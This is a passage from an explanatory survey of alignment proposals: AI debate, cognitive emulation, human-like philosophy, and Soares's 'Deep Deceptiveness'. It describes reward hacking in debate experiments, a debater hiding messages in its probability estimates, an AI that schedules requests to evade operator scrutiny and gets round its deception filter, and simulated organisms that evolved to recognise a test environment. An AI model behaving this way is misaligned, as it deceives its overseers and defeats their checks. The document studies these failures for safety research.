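To do better, Alice would have to know where the flaw is, so she gains nothing from a flaw that nobody can find. In the earlier form of debate, such a flaw let the dishonest side win.

But Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and the conclusion depends on each one. Bob again says that exactly one is false. Alice can correctly bet that any step is more likely to be true than he says, but she gains only 0.001 points, so Bob can deny a true conclusion with almost no penalty.

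The protocol therefore requires stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the smaller claims cause an error of at most ρε in the probability of the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. To deny this claim, Bob has to cast doubt on a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives Alice a large error to bet on.

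| True argument | How Bob can deny the conclusion | Error in his estimate for each supporting claim | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps have to be true | Say that one unknown step is false | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two thirds of studies favour the drug, and the claim needs only a majority | Say that an unknown quarter of the favourable studies are wrong | 1 in 4 | 4 |

The steps in these two arguments could be equally human-like, and a line of algebra may even be easier to check than a medical study. The drug argument suits the protocol better because its steps fit together in a way that lets the conclusion hold despite many separate mistakes. Checking steps can therefore support a conclusion about the whole argument, but making each step easier to follow wouldn't make an unstable argument stable.

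Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if Alice is honest, can answer every question her argument raises and has a stable argument, she can guarantee herself a certain average score, however clever Bob is. They also proved that if she often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average below that score and needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers. Only the first result requires stability, so an honest Alice may lose with a true but unstable argument, but a dishonest Alice can't gain by making hers unstable.

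Using stable arguments could greatly reduce the number of debates needed for training. Suppose Alice splits each claim into ten and does this three times, giving 1,000 final claims. If Bob searched at random, he would find a single flaw about once in 10³ debates. With a stable argument, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρ³ instead, which is 64 if ρ = 4. In a mathematical proof where all ten claims matter at every split, ρ is 10, so there is no reduction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check the mathematical parts of an argument, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

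The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so the splits have to be small. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing that strategy requires the true answers, so developers couldn't use it to train him.

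Even defining stability correctly was hard. An earlier version of the paper used a definition that made the main theorem's proof fail. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator. The questions tested comprehension of long passages, and more capable models replaced the human judge. Training consistently failed to produce truthful arguments. Either the provers learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates settled into a pattern that gave the judge no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the strategies the game rewards in theory and those the models can learn through training.

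That concern is reasonable because the theorem doesn't show how to train Bob. But their main model had only about a billion parameters, and before training it sometimes failed to state a valid probability. They also used the version of the theory that contained the error. So the result is weak evidence about how the corrected protocol would work with a capable model.

A simpler kind of debate did better in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Reward hacking means scoring well in training in a way the designers didn't want. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell.

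Adding a critic, played by the same model, kept the judge accurate for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers to train the model. But the critic could fool the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful explanation.

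The judge in these debates decided only whether the final answer was right, and the debaters didn't narrow their dispute to a single step. The experiment is good evidence that an opponent can help a weak judge during training, but it doesn't test whether either side can find a flaw hidden in a long argument.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate did better than an arrangement in which the judge hears from one model, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. AI judges may also be a poor substitute for people, given the result of an October 2026 experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

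### Honest steps that carry a hidden message

A debater can pursue another goal even when the debate reaches the right verdict. A model might argue correctly that a drug works but cite only the studies that make its manufacturer look good. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this problem in the doubly-efficient protocol. The judge estimates the true probabilities from a sample, so Alice's probabilities only have to be accurate to within a small margin. She can use that margin to send a message, for example by making her estimates slightly too high to mean one thing and slightly too low to mean another.

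Each estimate reveals very little, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Alice can still win the debate honestly, and a judge who checks any one estimate will find it accurate enough. Holland and colleagues showed this in a mathematical model, so it isn't evidence that current systems do it. As a defence, they propose that Bob compare Alice's estimates over several rounds and look for errors that keep leaning the same way.

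## Cognitive emulation: an unbroken chain of human reasoning

Debate leaves the models' thinking unrestricted. In February 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture proposed restricting that thinking, an idea they called cognitive emulation, or CoEm. A CoEm would solve problems the way people do, using parts its builders understand.

Conjecture wanted this to produce a bounded system, but didn't claim that the system would be aligned. Developers can predict a bounded system's abilities and keep them within known limits, whether or not the system shares their aims.

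### Keeping the Magic small

Leahy and Alfour use "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most of a large language model is Magic, and so is a lot of human intuition. Developers usually make models more capable by adding more Magic, so they can't predict what a new model will be able to do. People discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release.

The builders of a CoEm would join simple parts together, use as little Magic as they could, and keep track of where they used it. The programming language Rust does something similar. It normally prevents a program from misusing the computer's memory, but a programmer can give up that protection within a section labelled "unsafe". If a memory error occurs, programmers know to check those sections first.

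Conjecture wants to emulate thought processes rather than brains. It accepts either ordinary code or a neural network for each part of the system, as long as the part produces the result human reasoning would and does nothing unexpected in the background. The second condition is Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem on a smaller scale. This condition is easy to meet for a few lines of code that add two numbers, but much harder for a network that writes a program.

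The proposal also includes a test, which is that any arrangement that relies on people should keep working much as before if CoEms replace them. For example, if a company replaced the clerks in its accounts office, the checks that caught the clerks' mistakes should also catch the machines'. But the machines will also pay a supplier that the manager has made up, just as the clerks did.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) lists what the builders would give up: relying on ever larger models, releasing autonomous agents, and training one network to handle everything from the request to the action. They would instead build libraries of small routines that work at a human level, with a person supervising how the system uses them.

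### The computer on Leahy's desk

Leahy cites his own computer as his main evidence that such a system could do anything impressive. He told Clearer Thinking that he doesn't really know how it works, but could find out. An engineer at Apple could show him the plans for the processor, a textbook could teach him the physics of transistors, and he could read the source code of the operating system. This would take an enormous amount of work, but he would never reach a part that nobody could explain.

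His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thousands of people built the computer by sharing their work in words, drawings and code.
2. Whatever they shared had to be simple enough for someone else to follow.
3. So steps that people can follow are enough to produce something no single person could make.
4. A machine that took only steps of this kind could do similarly difficult work, and people could check any part of it.

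Leahy doesn't think all science has to work this way. He imagines a species whose children inherit their parents' memories, so its scientists could make leaps that nobody could teach to an outsider. He expects neural networks to learn such leaps unless their builders prevent it.

Leahy largely agreed with Greenberg's point about scientists' hunches. He thought it might take 50 years of research to reproduce human intuition cleanly, but that large language models already capture most of what a CoEm would need from it. A CoEm would therefore use neural networks where a person would use intuition. He argued that these neural parts can stay small because scientists can only share a hunch through language, which carries far less information than the hunch itself. People can also keep only about seven things in mind at once, and need paper for longer sums. Whatever connects one person's work to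 the next must therefore be fairly simple. Leahy thinks people overrate lone geniuses and underrate tools and institutions. He wasn't certain that his plan would work.

This argument works better for engineering than for chess, Conjecture's own example, because engineers have to explain their designs to each other, while chess players can win without explaining anything. A club player who commented on the proposal said that he looks only a few moves ahead, no further than he did as a beginner. He said he had improved because thousands of puzzles and games had given him a sense of which moves are good, though he couldn't put it into words. If strong players are like him, a machine that plays chess for human reasons would be mostly Magic.

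Even when people write everything down, the result can be impossible to understand. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, retell a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database, which has millions of lines of code and thousands of settings that affect each other in undocumented ways. When programmers change a line, they run millions of tests over several days, then adjust the settings until the failures go away.

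Leahy and Alfour tell this story to argue that AI development is even worse, since a neural network has no readable code. But the story also counts against the simple version of Leahy's argument. Programmers wrote the database in a language other programmers can read, and no step in making it was superhuman. The difference between the database and Leahy's computer is that nobody kept track of how the pieces of the database fit together.

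### A trace and a story told afterwards

If someone who can't write code asks GPT-4 for a program, they can't tell whether it does what they wanted or contains something malicious. Leahy said that a finished CoEm would supply the program along with a causal trace, a record of each decision, the evidence for it and the reasoning that led to the next one. The user could ask why the system made any of these decisions, and keep asking until they reached a cited fact or a step of logic.

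For example, a landlord who uses such a system to send rent reminders might notice that one tenant never gets any. The trace leads to a rule that skips tenants who pay by standing order, and then to a bank record that lists this tenant as one of them. The landlord can check the record and correct it if it is wrong.

GPT-4 might give the same explanation if the landlord asked, but it would come up with it afterwards, and nothing would guarantee that it described the real cause. A simple test is to change the bank record and run the system again. If the record was the cause, the tenant will now get a reminder. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition would fail a test like this. The reasoning a model writes before it answers may not cause the answer either.

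A CoEm has an advantage here because it is a software system with neural networks inside it. Leahy was careful not to call it a model. Ordinary code decides which part receives which question, so it can record this accurately. The record can also show what each network received and answered, but not why it gave that answer. If a network had read the tenant's emails and concluded that the tenant paid by standing order, the landlord would have to read the emails too or trust the conclusion. The value of a trace therefore depends on how small the builders can keep the Magic, and the 2023 proposal didn't estimate how small that could be.

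A complete trace can also describe a harmful plan. If a thief used the system to hide stolen money in a million small transfers, the trace would record every transfer, with a sound reason for each. Someone would still have to read enough of the trace to ask where the money came from.

### Bounded but not aligned

Greenberg asked Leahy how the trace leads to safety. Leahy replied that it doesn't give you alignment. He said that if a user asked to be shot in the foot, a CoEm "takes off the whole leg". He didn't know how to build an aligned system, or even where to start.

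Conjecture wrote that a malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster, and that it aimed to make avoiding one possible. In its July introduction, it described this aim as moving from a world where the main risk is misalignment to one where the main risk is misuse.

Leahy doesn't think of a CoEm as an agent. It has no personality or emotions, and a person supplies its goals. He wants it to let one person do the work of about a thousand, without giving anyone a mind a thousand times more intelligent. A CoEm shouldn't be able to invent any technology that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, couldn't have. Leahy expects that such technologies exist and would be extremely dangerous.

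But users could easily remove this limit. Leahy gave the example of someone who runs the system in a loop, so that it keeps acting on its own results, and tells it to build nanotechnology. He said this would break the limit and the user would die. He also expected that breaking the safety rules would often make the system more powerful, which gives people a reason to break them. He imagined developers following a 200-page safety manual and guarding the system as closely as a government guards its secrets, and he thought a leak would be catastrophic.

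Leahy had already described such a loop. AutoGPT, a program from 2023, repeatedly prompts GPT-4 for the next step, carries it out and feeds back the result. When Leahy asked it to do some impressive science, it searched the web for promising fields, opened a page, noted that a class of compounds looked useful for treating cancer, and began looking for papers about them. By default, it waited for him to approve each command. A research student might have done the same things in the same order, and Leahy said the process was very similar to how people solve problems. He also said he expects the world to end because of systems like AutoGPT, once they are more capable.

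So Leahy doesn't believe that human-like steps keep a system bounded. The same system could stay within bounds when a careful person asks it one question at a time but exceed them when someone leaves it running towards a distant goal. Someone who inspected only the steps couldn't tell these uses apart, so the safety claim depends on how people use the system as well as how they build it.

### What the human record covers

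The commenter Wei Dai doubted Conjecture's appeal to the human record and used the company's own post as evidence. Conjecture had withheld the technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Another commenter replied that food companies don't routinely and knowingly put poison in their products, and that medicine now does more good than harm, both improvements on Victorian times. That reply supports a modest version of Conjecture's claim, that institutions can make people's work safer, though they often need decades of accidents and new laws to do it.

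The human record may also depend on qualities that cognitive emulation leaves out. Conjecture expects that builders can mostly omit emotions, values and desires, since a system can reason like a person without them. But when Greenberg asked why people rarely do terrible things for money, Leahy said that most people dislike hurting others and that society punishes those who do. Conjecture also acknowledges in a footnote to the proposal that laws assume emotional and cultural limits on people's behaviour. A machine that reasons like us but feels no guilt or fear of prison would lack some of what makes people safe. It would also lack greed and ambition, which might make it safer in other ways, but we can't tell from the human record which effect is larger.

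A CoEm departs still further from that record when it runs faster than a person or in many copies. One critic described a dilemma. A single human-level mind working at human speed offers a company little that it couldn't get by hiring someone. A thousand such minds running a thousand times faster would be far more useful, but they would form a different kind of system, with its own pressures that the builders would have to control.

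A thousand minds running at a thousand times human speed would do a million years of human thinking every year. Even if people could check a trace in a hundredth of the time a human would take to produce it, 10,000 of them would have to read full time to keep up. The builders could have other CoEms do the checking, as Christiano did with copies of his model, but they would then be relying on the same kind of system they were trying to check.

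Leahy himself thinks that human-level minds can be dangerous in large numbers. Earlier in the interview, he asked Greenberg to imagine 1,000 copies of an AI as intelligent as von Neumann, merciless and ten times as fast as a person, all trying to make as much money as possible. He thought they could probably destroy the world, or at least start a world war. A CoEm is supposed to give its user about 1,000 helpers too. They would be safer than the copies in his example because they would have no goals of their own and a careful person would direct them. Both differences matter, but neither depends on whether the helpers' reasoning is human-like.

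It also isn't clear where the human range ends. One commenter pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until someone invented a way of writing numbers in which a digit's position gives its value. They became much better at it without any change to their brains. The commenter added that a person who knew no physics could have looked into Einstein's mind and understood nothing. Human-like thinkers with enough time might invent methods that no outsider could follow, even though each thinker had learned them in small, ordinary steps.

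Conjecture accepts part of this objection. In another footnote, it says it doesn't expect human thinking to stay sound after something like 100,000 years of self-improvement. The thousand fast minds would do 100,000 years of thinking in about five weeks. That is also far outside human experience, though it isn't the same as self-improvement.

A commenter suggested that fast copies might want to escape human control but probably wouldn't want to wipe out humanity if they kept something like human values. Another replied that Conjecture promises to contain the system, not to give it human values. Since Conjecture hopes to leave most values out, it can't count on them if the containment fails.

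### From a proposal to programming tools

Several readers complained that the 2023 post gave too little detail to judge the approach. One wrote that if people knew how to build human-like systems without Magic, there wouldn't be much of an alignment problem left. Another thought the approach resembled the AI research of earlier decades, which had worked badly until developers gave up on understanding every part and turned to neural networks.

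Conjecture admitted that its approach was slower. It compared Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a great deal of specialised human work to build, with AlphaZero, which learned the game on its own and plays far better. AlphaZero is also simpler in a sense, because its builders had to put in much less knowledge about chess.

The 2024 roadmap has five phases, with cognitive emulation at the end.

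| Phase | Aim | Progress by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Make it easy to write and run programs that use language models | An online platform called Tactics, open to users |
| Programming language | Let programmers control language models precisely | A language called CTAC, which Leahy and Alfour call an early proof of concept |
| More tasks | Combine many small programs without losing track of them | Some debugging tools, not ready for wider release |
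| Harder tasks | Teach a model new things and know what it learned | Internal research, which they call highly speculative |
| Cognitive emulation | Write programs that reason as people do | Some work done, with the explanation left for another day |

The third phase deals with how safe parts combine. Leahy and Alfour write that adding simple features almost always makes a system complex, even though it seems that it shouldn't. Their example is Voyager, in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs, saving the ones that work and using them in later programs. Some have a clear purpose, such as making a chest or mining coal. Others, such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2", are less clear. A programmer could read any of these, but a library full of them would soon become hard to manage, because it isn't clear what each adds to the others or which one the next program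 should use.

Leahy and Alfour want people to review programs before they run, pause them while they run, and study the record afterwards. They also want better tools for measuring how complicated the whole system has become. These proposals are sensible ways to look for problems that arise between parts. They also show that by 2024 the two men expected engineers to have to work to keep the whole system manageable, even when every part is readable.

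In the fourth phase, Leahy and Alfour hope to reduce the Magic inside language models. They imagine training an "empty" model on patterns of language without any facts, then teaching it facts one at a time and watching what it concludes from each. A developer could then give a model only the knowledge it needed. They said this was too expensive for Conjecture, so they worked on adding knowledge to existing models while preventing side effects. For example, a model that learns from computer code might also pick up some human psychology from programmers' comments.

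A reader of the roadmap doubted that developers would stick to such rules, because they often accept a less understandable system in return for a more capable one. Leahy answered that anyone who did this would no longer be building a CoEm, but admitted that this was true only by definition. He considered the choice a political problem rather than a technical one. The reader thought it was a bad idea to rely on governments here, since the line between understandable and opaque systems is blurred and companies have a huge incentive to cross it. Christiano's scheme had faced the same pressure from faster competitors.

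Leahy agreed that CoEm couldn't succeed without political help. The roadmap assumes that the world chooses not to go straight to superintelligence. In the discussion that followed, he called his plan a "grubby engineering compromise" and the minimum developers need to do real science. He would have chosen a very different plan if he'd had unlimited money and 200 years. He was also working on policy through the campaign group ControlAI, because he thought technical research would be irrelevant if nobody could stop a reckless developer.

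Conjecture followed the roadmap that December with tutorials on using Tactics to build a text-based game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. Tactics and CTAC may well help programmers write clearer AI software. But Leahy and Alfour reported no test of whether a system built with these tools stays within human abilities, the property that was supposed to make a CoEm safe.

### Human-like reasoning in situations no human has faced

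The human record gives little guidance when a system faces a situation that no person has been in. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) is about how an AI should reason in such cases. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

He is interested in philosophy as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, a philosopher might define knowledge as a true belief that someone has good reason to hold, then consider a person who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. The person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people wouldn't say this person knew the time. The philosopher can change the definition or decide that the intuition is wrong, and goes back and forth until the definition and the intuitions agree. An AI that tries to be honest or avoid harm will have to do something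 similar whenever it meets a case its training didn't cover.

Carlsmith calls philosophy "human-like" if people would endorse it on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because some philosophical questions may have no correct answer. For example, people might extend the same moral views in different ways and reach different conclusions about using pigs in medical experiments. They could still care a great deal about which way an AI chose. Teaching it to choose their way might be less like teaching it mathematics and more like bringing it up in a particular culture. Carlsmith accepts that people might still disagree after reflection, so developers would have to decide whose philosophy they meant.

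Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to be able to reason like this, and his main concern is whether they will. A very capable system could know exactly how people would extend their idea of manipulation to a new case and still not act on that knowledge.

Manipulation is his most important example. Teachers can roughly predict how their students will react to what they say, but a superintelligent AI might predict people's reactions far more precisely. Suppose it isn't sure whether some way of influencing a user is acceptable, and decides to ask. It can tell that the user will say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, so its choice of wording determines the answer. At other times, the situation may be too complicated to explain, or there may be no time to ask, so the AI has to judge for itself what counts as manipulation.

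In most of Leahy's examples, a step that a person would take is also one that another person can check. But in Carlsmith's example, the AI could reason exactly as people would want and still reach a conclusion that nobody can check. A trace wouldn't solve this, because the AI would have to simplify it for readers, and how it did so could also influence them. Conjecture's answer would be to avoid building anything that much more capable than its users. That is a good reason to want a bounded system, provided the bound holds when many copies run at high speed.

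Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems need perfect philosophy to be safe. It takes no subtle reasoning to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. People also often make philosophical mistakes without causing a catastrophe. An AI with a slightly different idea of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could still behave honestly in every case that matters. He would first build systems that avoid the obvious dangers, then use them to help with the harder questions. But he worries that the problem of manipulation must be addressed sooner, because those systems might already be able to manipulate the researchers they are helping.

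To make progress now, he suggests collecting examples of skilled people working out how a concept applies to a real decision, and training models on them. Researchers could also let models reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and see what they conclude. Judging the results will be difficult because people can't confirm an AI's view of what counts as manipulation by waiting to see what happens, as they can with a forecast. They can only ask whether they agree with its reasoning, and a manipulative AI could influence their answer.

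## A thought experiment: deception without a deceptive step

Carlsmith's AI knows that it might be manipulating a user and has to decide whether to go ahead. *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), by Nate Soares of MIRI, describes a system that misleads its operators without ever considering whether to. Soares wrote it after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that just training an AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working. He calls the story fanciful and expects the reasoning of real systems to be stranger, but he thinks it illustrates a real problem.

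### A request to the laboratory

An AI system is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends experiments to a laboratory for people to carry out. Its developers penalised deceptive output during training, so it has an internal filter that cuts off thoughts leading towards deception, including thoughts about the operators reviewing its work.

The system sends its experiments in batches for efficiency, and the latest batch is the longest so far. An inspector looking only at this step would see tests of how proteins fold and ideas for making enzymes more productive.

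Next, the system checks the batch for flaws by reducing the plan to its simplest form and looking for what could go wrong, a method that has recently worked well. For example, a detailed plan for one soldier to attack a battalion reduces to "one soldier attacks a battalion", which makes the flaw obvious. Here the plan reduces to sending a very long set of instructions. Long instructions once caused faults in a parallel computer, so the system adds some redundancy, which an inspector would probably approve.

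The system repeats the check more thoroughly and finds that record-breaking requests have delayed the lab, with the delays growing faster than the requests. It extrapolates from this trend and estimates a more than 1% chance that the new request would lock up the lab for 200 years. The delays actually happen because the operators read unusually long requests and often reject them. The system has no information about this because its developers kept rejected requests out of its training and memory, so that it wouldn't learn to resist interruption. An inspector would see a strange forecast that follows from the data, and a system trying to avoid a serious accident, as its developers had trained it to do.

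The system then looks for ways to avoid the delay. It tries to shorten the batch, and considers having the lab build biological computers that could work out the instructions themselves, but sets this second idea aside as too much work. When it studies past delays, it finds that unfamiliar requests take longer than familiar ones and that delays vary with the kind of questions the operators ask that day. This line of thought leads towards the operators, so the filter stops it. An inspector would see ordinary data analysis and a filter working as intended.

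Another part of the system monitors stalled work and restarts the analysis. When the analysis stalls again, the monitor tries translating the problem into an abstract form and solving that, much as a child might turn sharing apples into a division sum. The abstract form is a network of points and weighted links, which the system already uses for strategy games and routing computer traffic. Some points stand for operators, and the weights show how carefully each operator tends to check requests. The system searches the network and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request after about a dozen much smaller ones.

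The filter doesn't react, because it has never been used on networks like this. Someone who watched only the search would see a routing problem and a correct answer. If the system follows this schedule, the operators will probably check the request less carefully.

The step before the search is harder to defend. A person who saw a record of how carefully each operator checks requests would have good reason to ask what it was for. The story is therefore more convincing if the inspector is an automatic filter, which recognises only the kinds of thought it was trained on, than if it is a person, who can ask what a number means. Soares warns, however, that a real system's reasoning would probably be much harder to read.

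### What the filter missed

Soares explains the failure by saying that "deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts". Misleading the operators would help the system get its experiments done. This fact depends on the operators, the lab and the goal, so it stays true even when developers remove every deceptive thought. A system that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to find a way to use this one.

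Developers can penalise thoughts about deception without making the system much less capable, but penalising a general technique, such as looking at a problem from a different angle, would do more damage because the system needs it for almost everything. If the system has 50 general techniques and solves a problem by using five of them in a row, there are 50⁵ possible sequences, or about 310 million. An inspector could approve all 50 techniques and still know very little about what the sequences can do. Developers may see no warning during training either, since the system can develop each technique on thousands of harmless problems before a combination of them misleads anyone.

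In the last part of the story, the system translates its solution back into the language of laboratory requests and finds that it had all the necessary knowledge from the start. It investigates why the analysis stalled and discovers that its thoughts fail on certain topics, so it now knows the filter is an obstacle. Soares mentions a more extreme case in which the system, again without a deceptive thought, writes another AI to do the job and doesn't copy the filter into it.

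*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* opens with a real example from 2000, when the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Eventually, the organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, stop replicating there and start again once the program released them. Ofria tried to make the test harder to recognise, but according to the essay, he finally solved the problem by watching for the specific behaviour he didn't want and shutting it down as it began.

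The organisms had no thoughts to inspect. Among the fast replicators, only those that happened to pause during the test survived. The example shows that selection can produce deceptive behaviour without any intent to deceive, though we can't infer from it how often this would happen in a system that reasons.

A worker in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy who understood the whole plan could object and stop the harm, but the system in Soares's case could see the whole plan and still choose the same steps, because it chooses steps for their results.

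### Danger in the plan

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, debated whether an AI could be much more intelligent than people without pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky described the dangerous kind of thinking as a search. The system considers possible plans, predicts and scores the result of each, and looks for the plan whose result scores highest. The steps in a plan affect its score only through the result they produce.

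This example uses Soares's laboratory, with invented figures. The score is the expected number of experiments the lab will start without delay.

| Plan | Experiments requested | Chance that the lab starts without delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the whole batch today | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Send half the batch today | 50 | 70% | 35 |
| Send the whole batch on Friday, after a dozen small requests | 100 | 95% | 95 |

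Every figure in the table could be accurate, and none is about deception. Friday scores highest because the operators are less likely to read the request closely then, but the search can choose Friday from the 95% figure alone.

Yudkowsky argued that developers can't easily confine such abilities to one subject. A system that drives red cars well can also drive blue ones, even if it never has, because the two tasks are so similar. Similarly, a system that has learned to work around delays in a computer has learned much of what it needs to work around delays that people cause. Shah (2022), summarising Yudkowsky's side of the debate, adds that developers will probably build such systems first, because they are the simplest way to get plans with a very large effect on the world.

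In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that danger is inherent in any sequence of actions that achieves a hard enough outcome. He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat. On this view, carrying out the plan would be dangerous even if the system that produced it had no goals of its own. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* applies the point to a system that only proposes plans, and attributes the problem to the difficulty of the search rather than to the AI that makes the decisions.

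A short calculation shows why success can be a bad sign. If misleading people makes a plan r times as likely to succeed, then:

odds that a successful plan misleads people = r × odds that any plan does

Suppose one plan in 1,000 misleads people, and misleading plans are r times as likely to succeed as honest ones. If r is 100, about 9% of the successful plans are misleading, and if r is 10,000, about 91% are. For an easy task, where honest plans work just as well, r is close to 1 and success is almost no evidence about whether a plan is honest. Bensinger's argument is therefore strongest for feats that honest plans hardly ever achieve. It isn't obvious which feats those are, since people have built computers and eradicated smallpox with plans they could largely explain to one another.

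### Whether scruples reach the plan

A system that reasons like a person would mostly think of plans like those people have used before, rather than picking plans at random, and it might reject some because they seemed wrong. Both habits would make misleading plans rarer among those it considers. A commenter on Bensinger's essay made a similar point about training, which favours simple solutions rather than choosing at random among everything that works. The commenter wasn't sure how much this mattered to Bensinger's claim, which is about plans, not trained networks.

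One of Soares's readers gave an example of how scruples might work. The owners of a business have rules they won't break. One owner suggests describing the business as a network of points, letting a computer find the best path through it, and hiring contractors to carry out whatever the computer recommends. Another owner objects that this is just a way around the rules, and refuses unless they can check that the path doesn't require a contractor to break them. Soares's system used the same trick, and the owner catches it by asking what the translation into a network is for. A filter that checked the purpose of every new method would be much harder to get around.

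Other readers replied that such a filter would have to use all of the system's intelligence and improve as the system did. A system with that filter would be actively trying to avoid deception, and nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a goal. These readers accept that a system with the right motives would be safe. If they are right, its safety comes from those motives, and human-like steps don't prove that the system has them.

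Another objection is that Soares made failure inevitable by having the system use its full intelligence to design the bacterium but avoid deception only by reflex. A system that also wanted to be honest could search for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and treat finding one as a success. A sceptic replied that a system would probably regard its trained reflexes as obstacles, and that honesty is harder to define for training than a concrete goal like inventing something.

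The objector answered that a system can pursue two competing goals without abandoning either. Suppose it divides 100 hours between two projects and tries to maximise log(A) + log(B), where A and B are the hours it gives to each. The best division is 50 hours each. Giving one project almost no time would make the sum extremely low, so the system has reason to keep working on both. This shows that a stable balance is possible, but not that training would produce one. The objector admitted that penalising an AI for deception looks the same, by default, as penalising it for getting caught.

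Human scruples also have gaps. Soares points out that people who would never stab a line of 100 civilians may still drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. One reader recalled the economist Robin Hanson's view that people find it hard to lie convincingly, so their brains supply more respectable motives that they sincerely believe. For example, someone might leave a partner because of the partner's low social status, but sincerely say that the two of them didn't get along. Each thought leading up to this is human, and none is a conscious lie.

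### Rules and obedience

Ngo doubted that intelligence has to come with human-like ambition. He thought people pursue power partly because of drives that evolution gave them, and that developers could train AI systems to answer questions without creating similar drives. GPT-3 could do some reasoning tasks, but it became incoherent over longer periods. He also noted in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI had met several grand challenges, including chess, with far less general systems than people had expected to need.

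Yudkowsky agreed that a system that only proved mathematical theorems might become superhuman without becoming dangerous in this way. He said he would switch to working on one immediately if that were enough to prevent a catastrophe, but he didn't think it was. Ngo's point about GPT-3 is also weaker now, because developers deliberately train models to carry out long tasks and so can't count on a short attention span to keep a system harmless.

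Ngo also suggested training a system to be obedient. If developers rewarded obedience across a lot of data, he expected it to become a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes act against that instinct, but he thought a constraint that strong would be a good starting point. Yudkowsky replied with his usual worry that training can produce goals the designers never intended. Ngo acknowledged that a system trained to obey might learn to win high ratings from people instead.

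Yudkowsky didn't think rules could replace a search for good results. Even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, because the world is complicated. A rulebook that worked as well as a goal would need a vast number of entries like "if you observe this, do that". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who followed the debate, answered that people like others to follow rules, even at some loss of competence, because rule-followers are easier to trust. That is a good reason to want an AI that follows rules, but competing developers may not accept the loss of competence.

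### Judging the plan and limiting the search

An overseer can check the whole plan as well as its steps. The operators in Soares's story could read the whole schedule and ask why the request has to wait until Friday. One of his readers suggested giving the finished plan back to the AI and using a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal state, to see whether the AI recognises the plan as deceptive. This could work however the system arrived at the plan. But the reader thought it would be hard to ensure that the system hadn't learned to write plans that fool the probe.

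Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, told Soares that people working on this problem mostly want to get an AI to report its reasoning faithfully, not just to penalise it for deception. He thought the system in the story didn't understand the consequences of its actions. That seems right for the part where it works out the schedule. If an AI reported that sending the request on Friday would make the operators less likely to read it, they would have what they needed to stop it.

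Soares replied that a more capable AI would understand its own reasoning but might not care about reporting it, and that shallow training in honesty might not last as the AI became more capable. He added that his essay wasn't a criticism of work on eliciting latent knowledge, and that solving that problem would teach researchers something about this one. Xu also asked why the system would use something as elaborate as a network when a more ordinary way around the filter might be easier to find. Soares called this a fair question and left it open.

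Whether checking the plan is enough depends partly on how many plans the system compares. Suppose one plan in a million misleads people, and misleading plans always score higher than honest ones. If the system compares N plans drawn independently, the chance that it chooses a misleading one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ. Now suppose a check rejects 99% of misleading plans and no honest ones, and the system keeps searching until it has the best plan that passes.

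| Plans compared | Chance of a misleading plan without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Practically certain | 63% |

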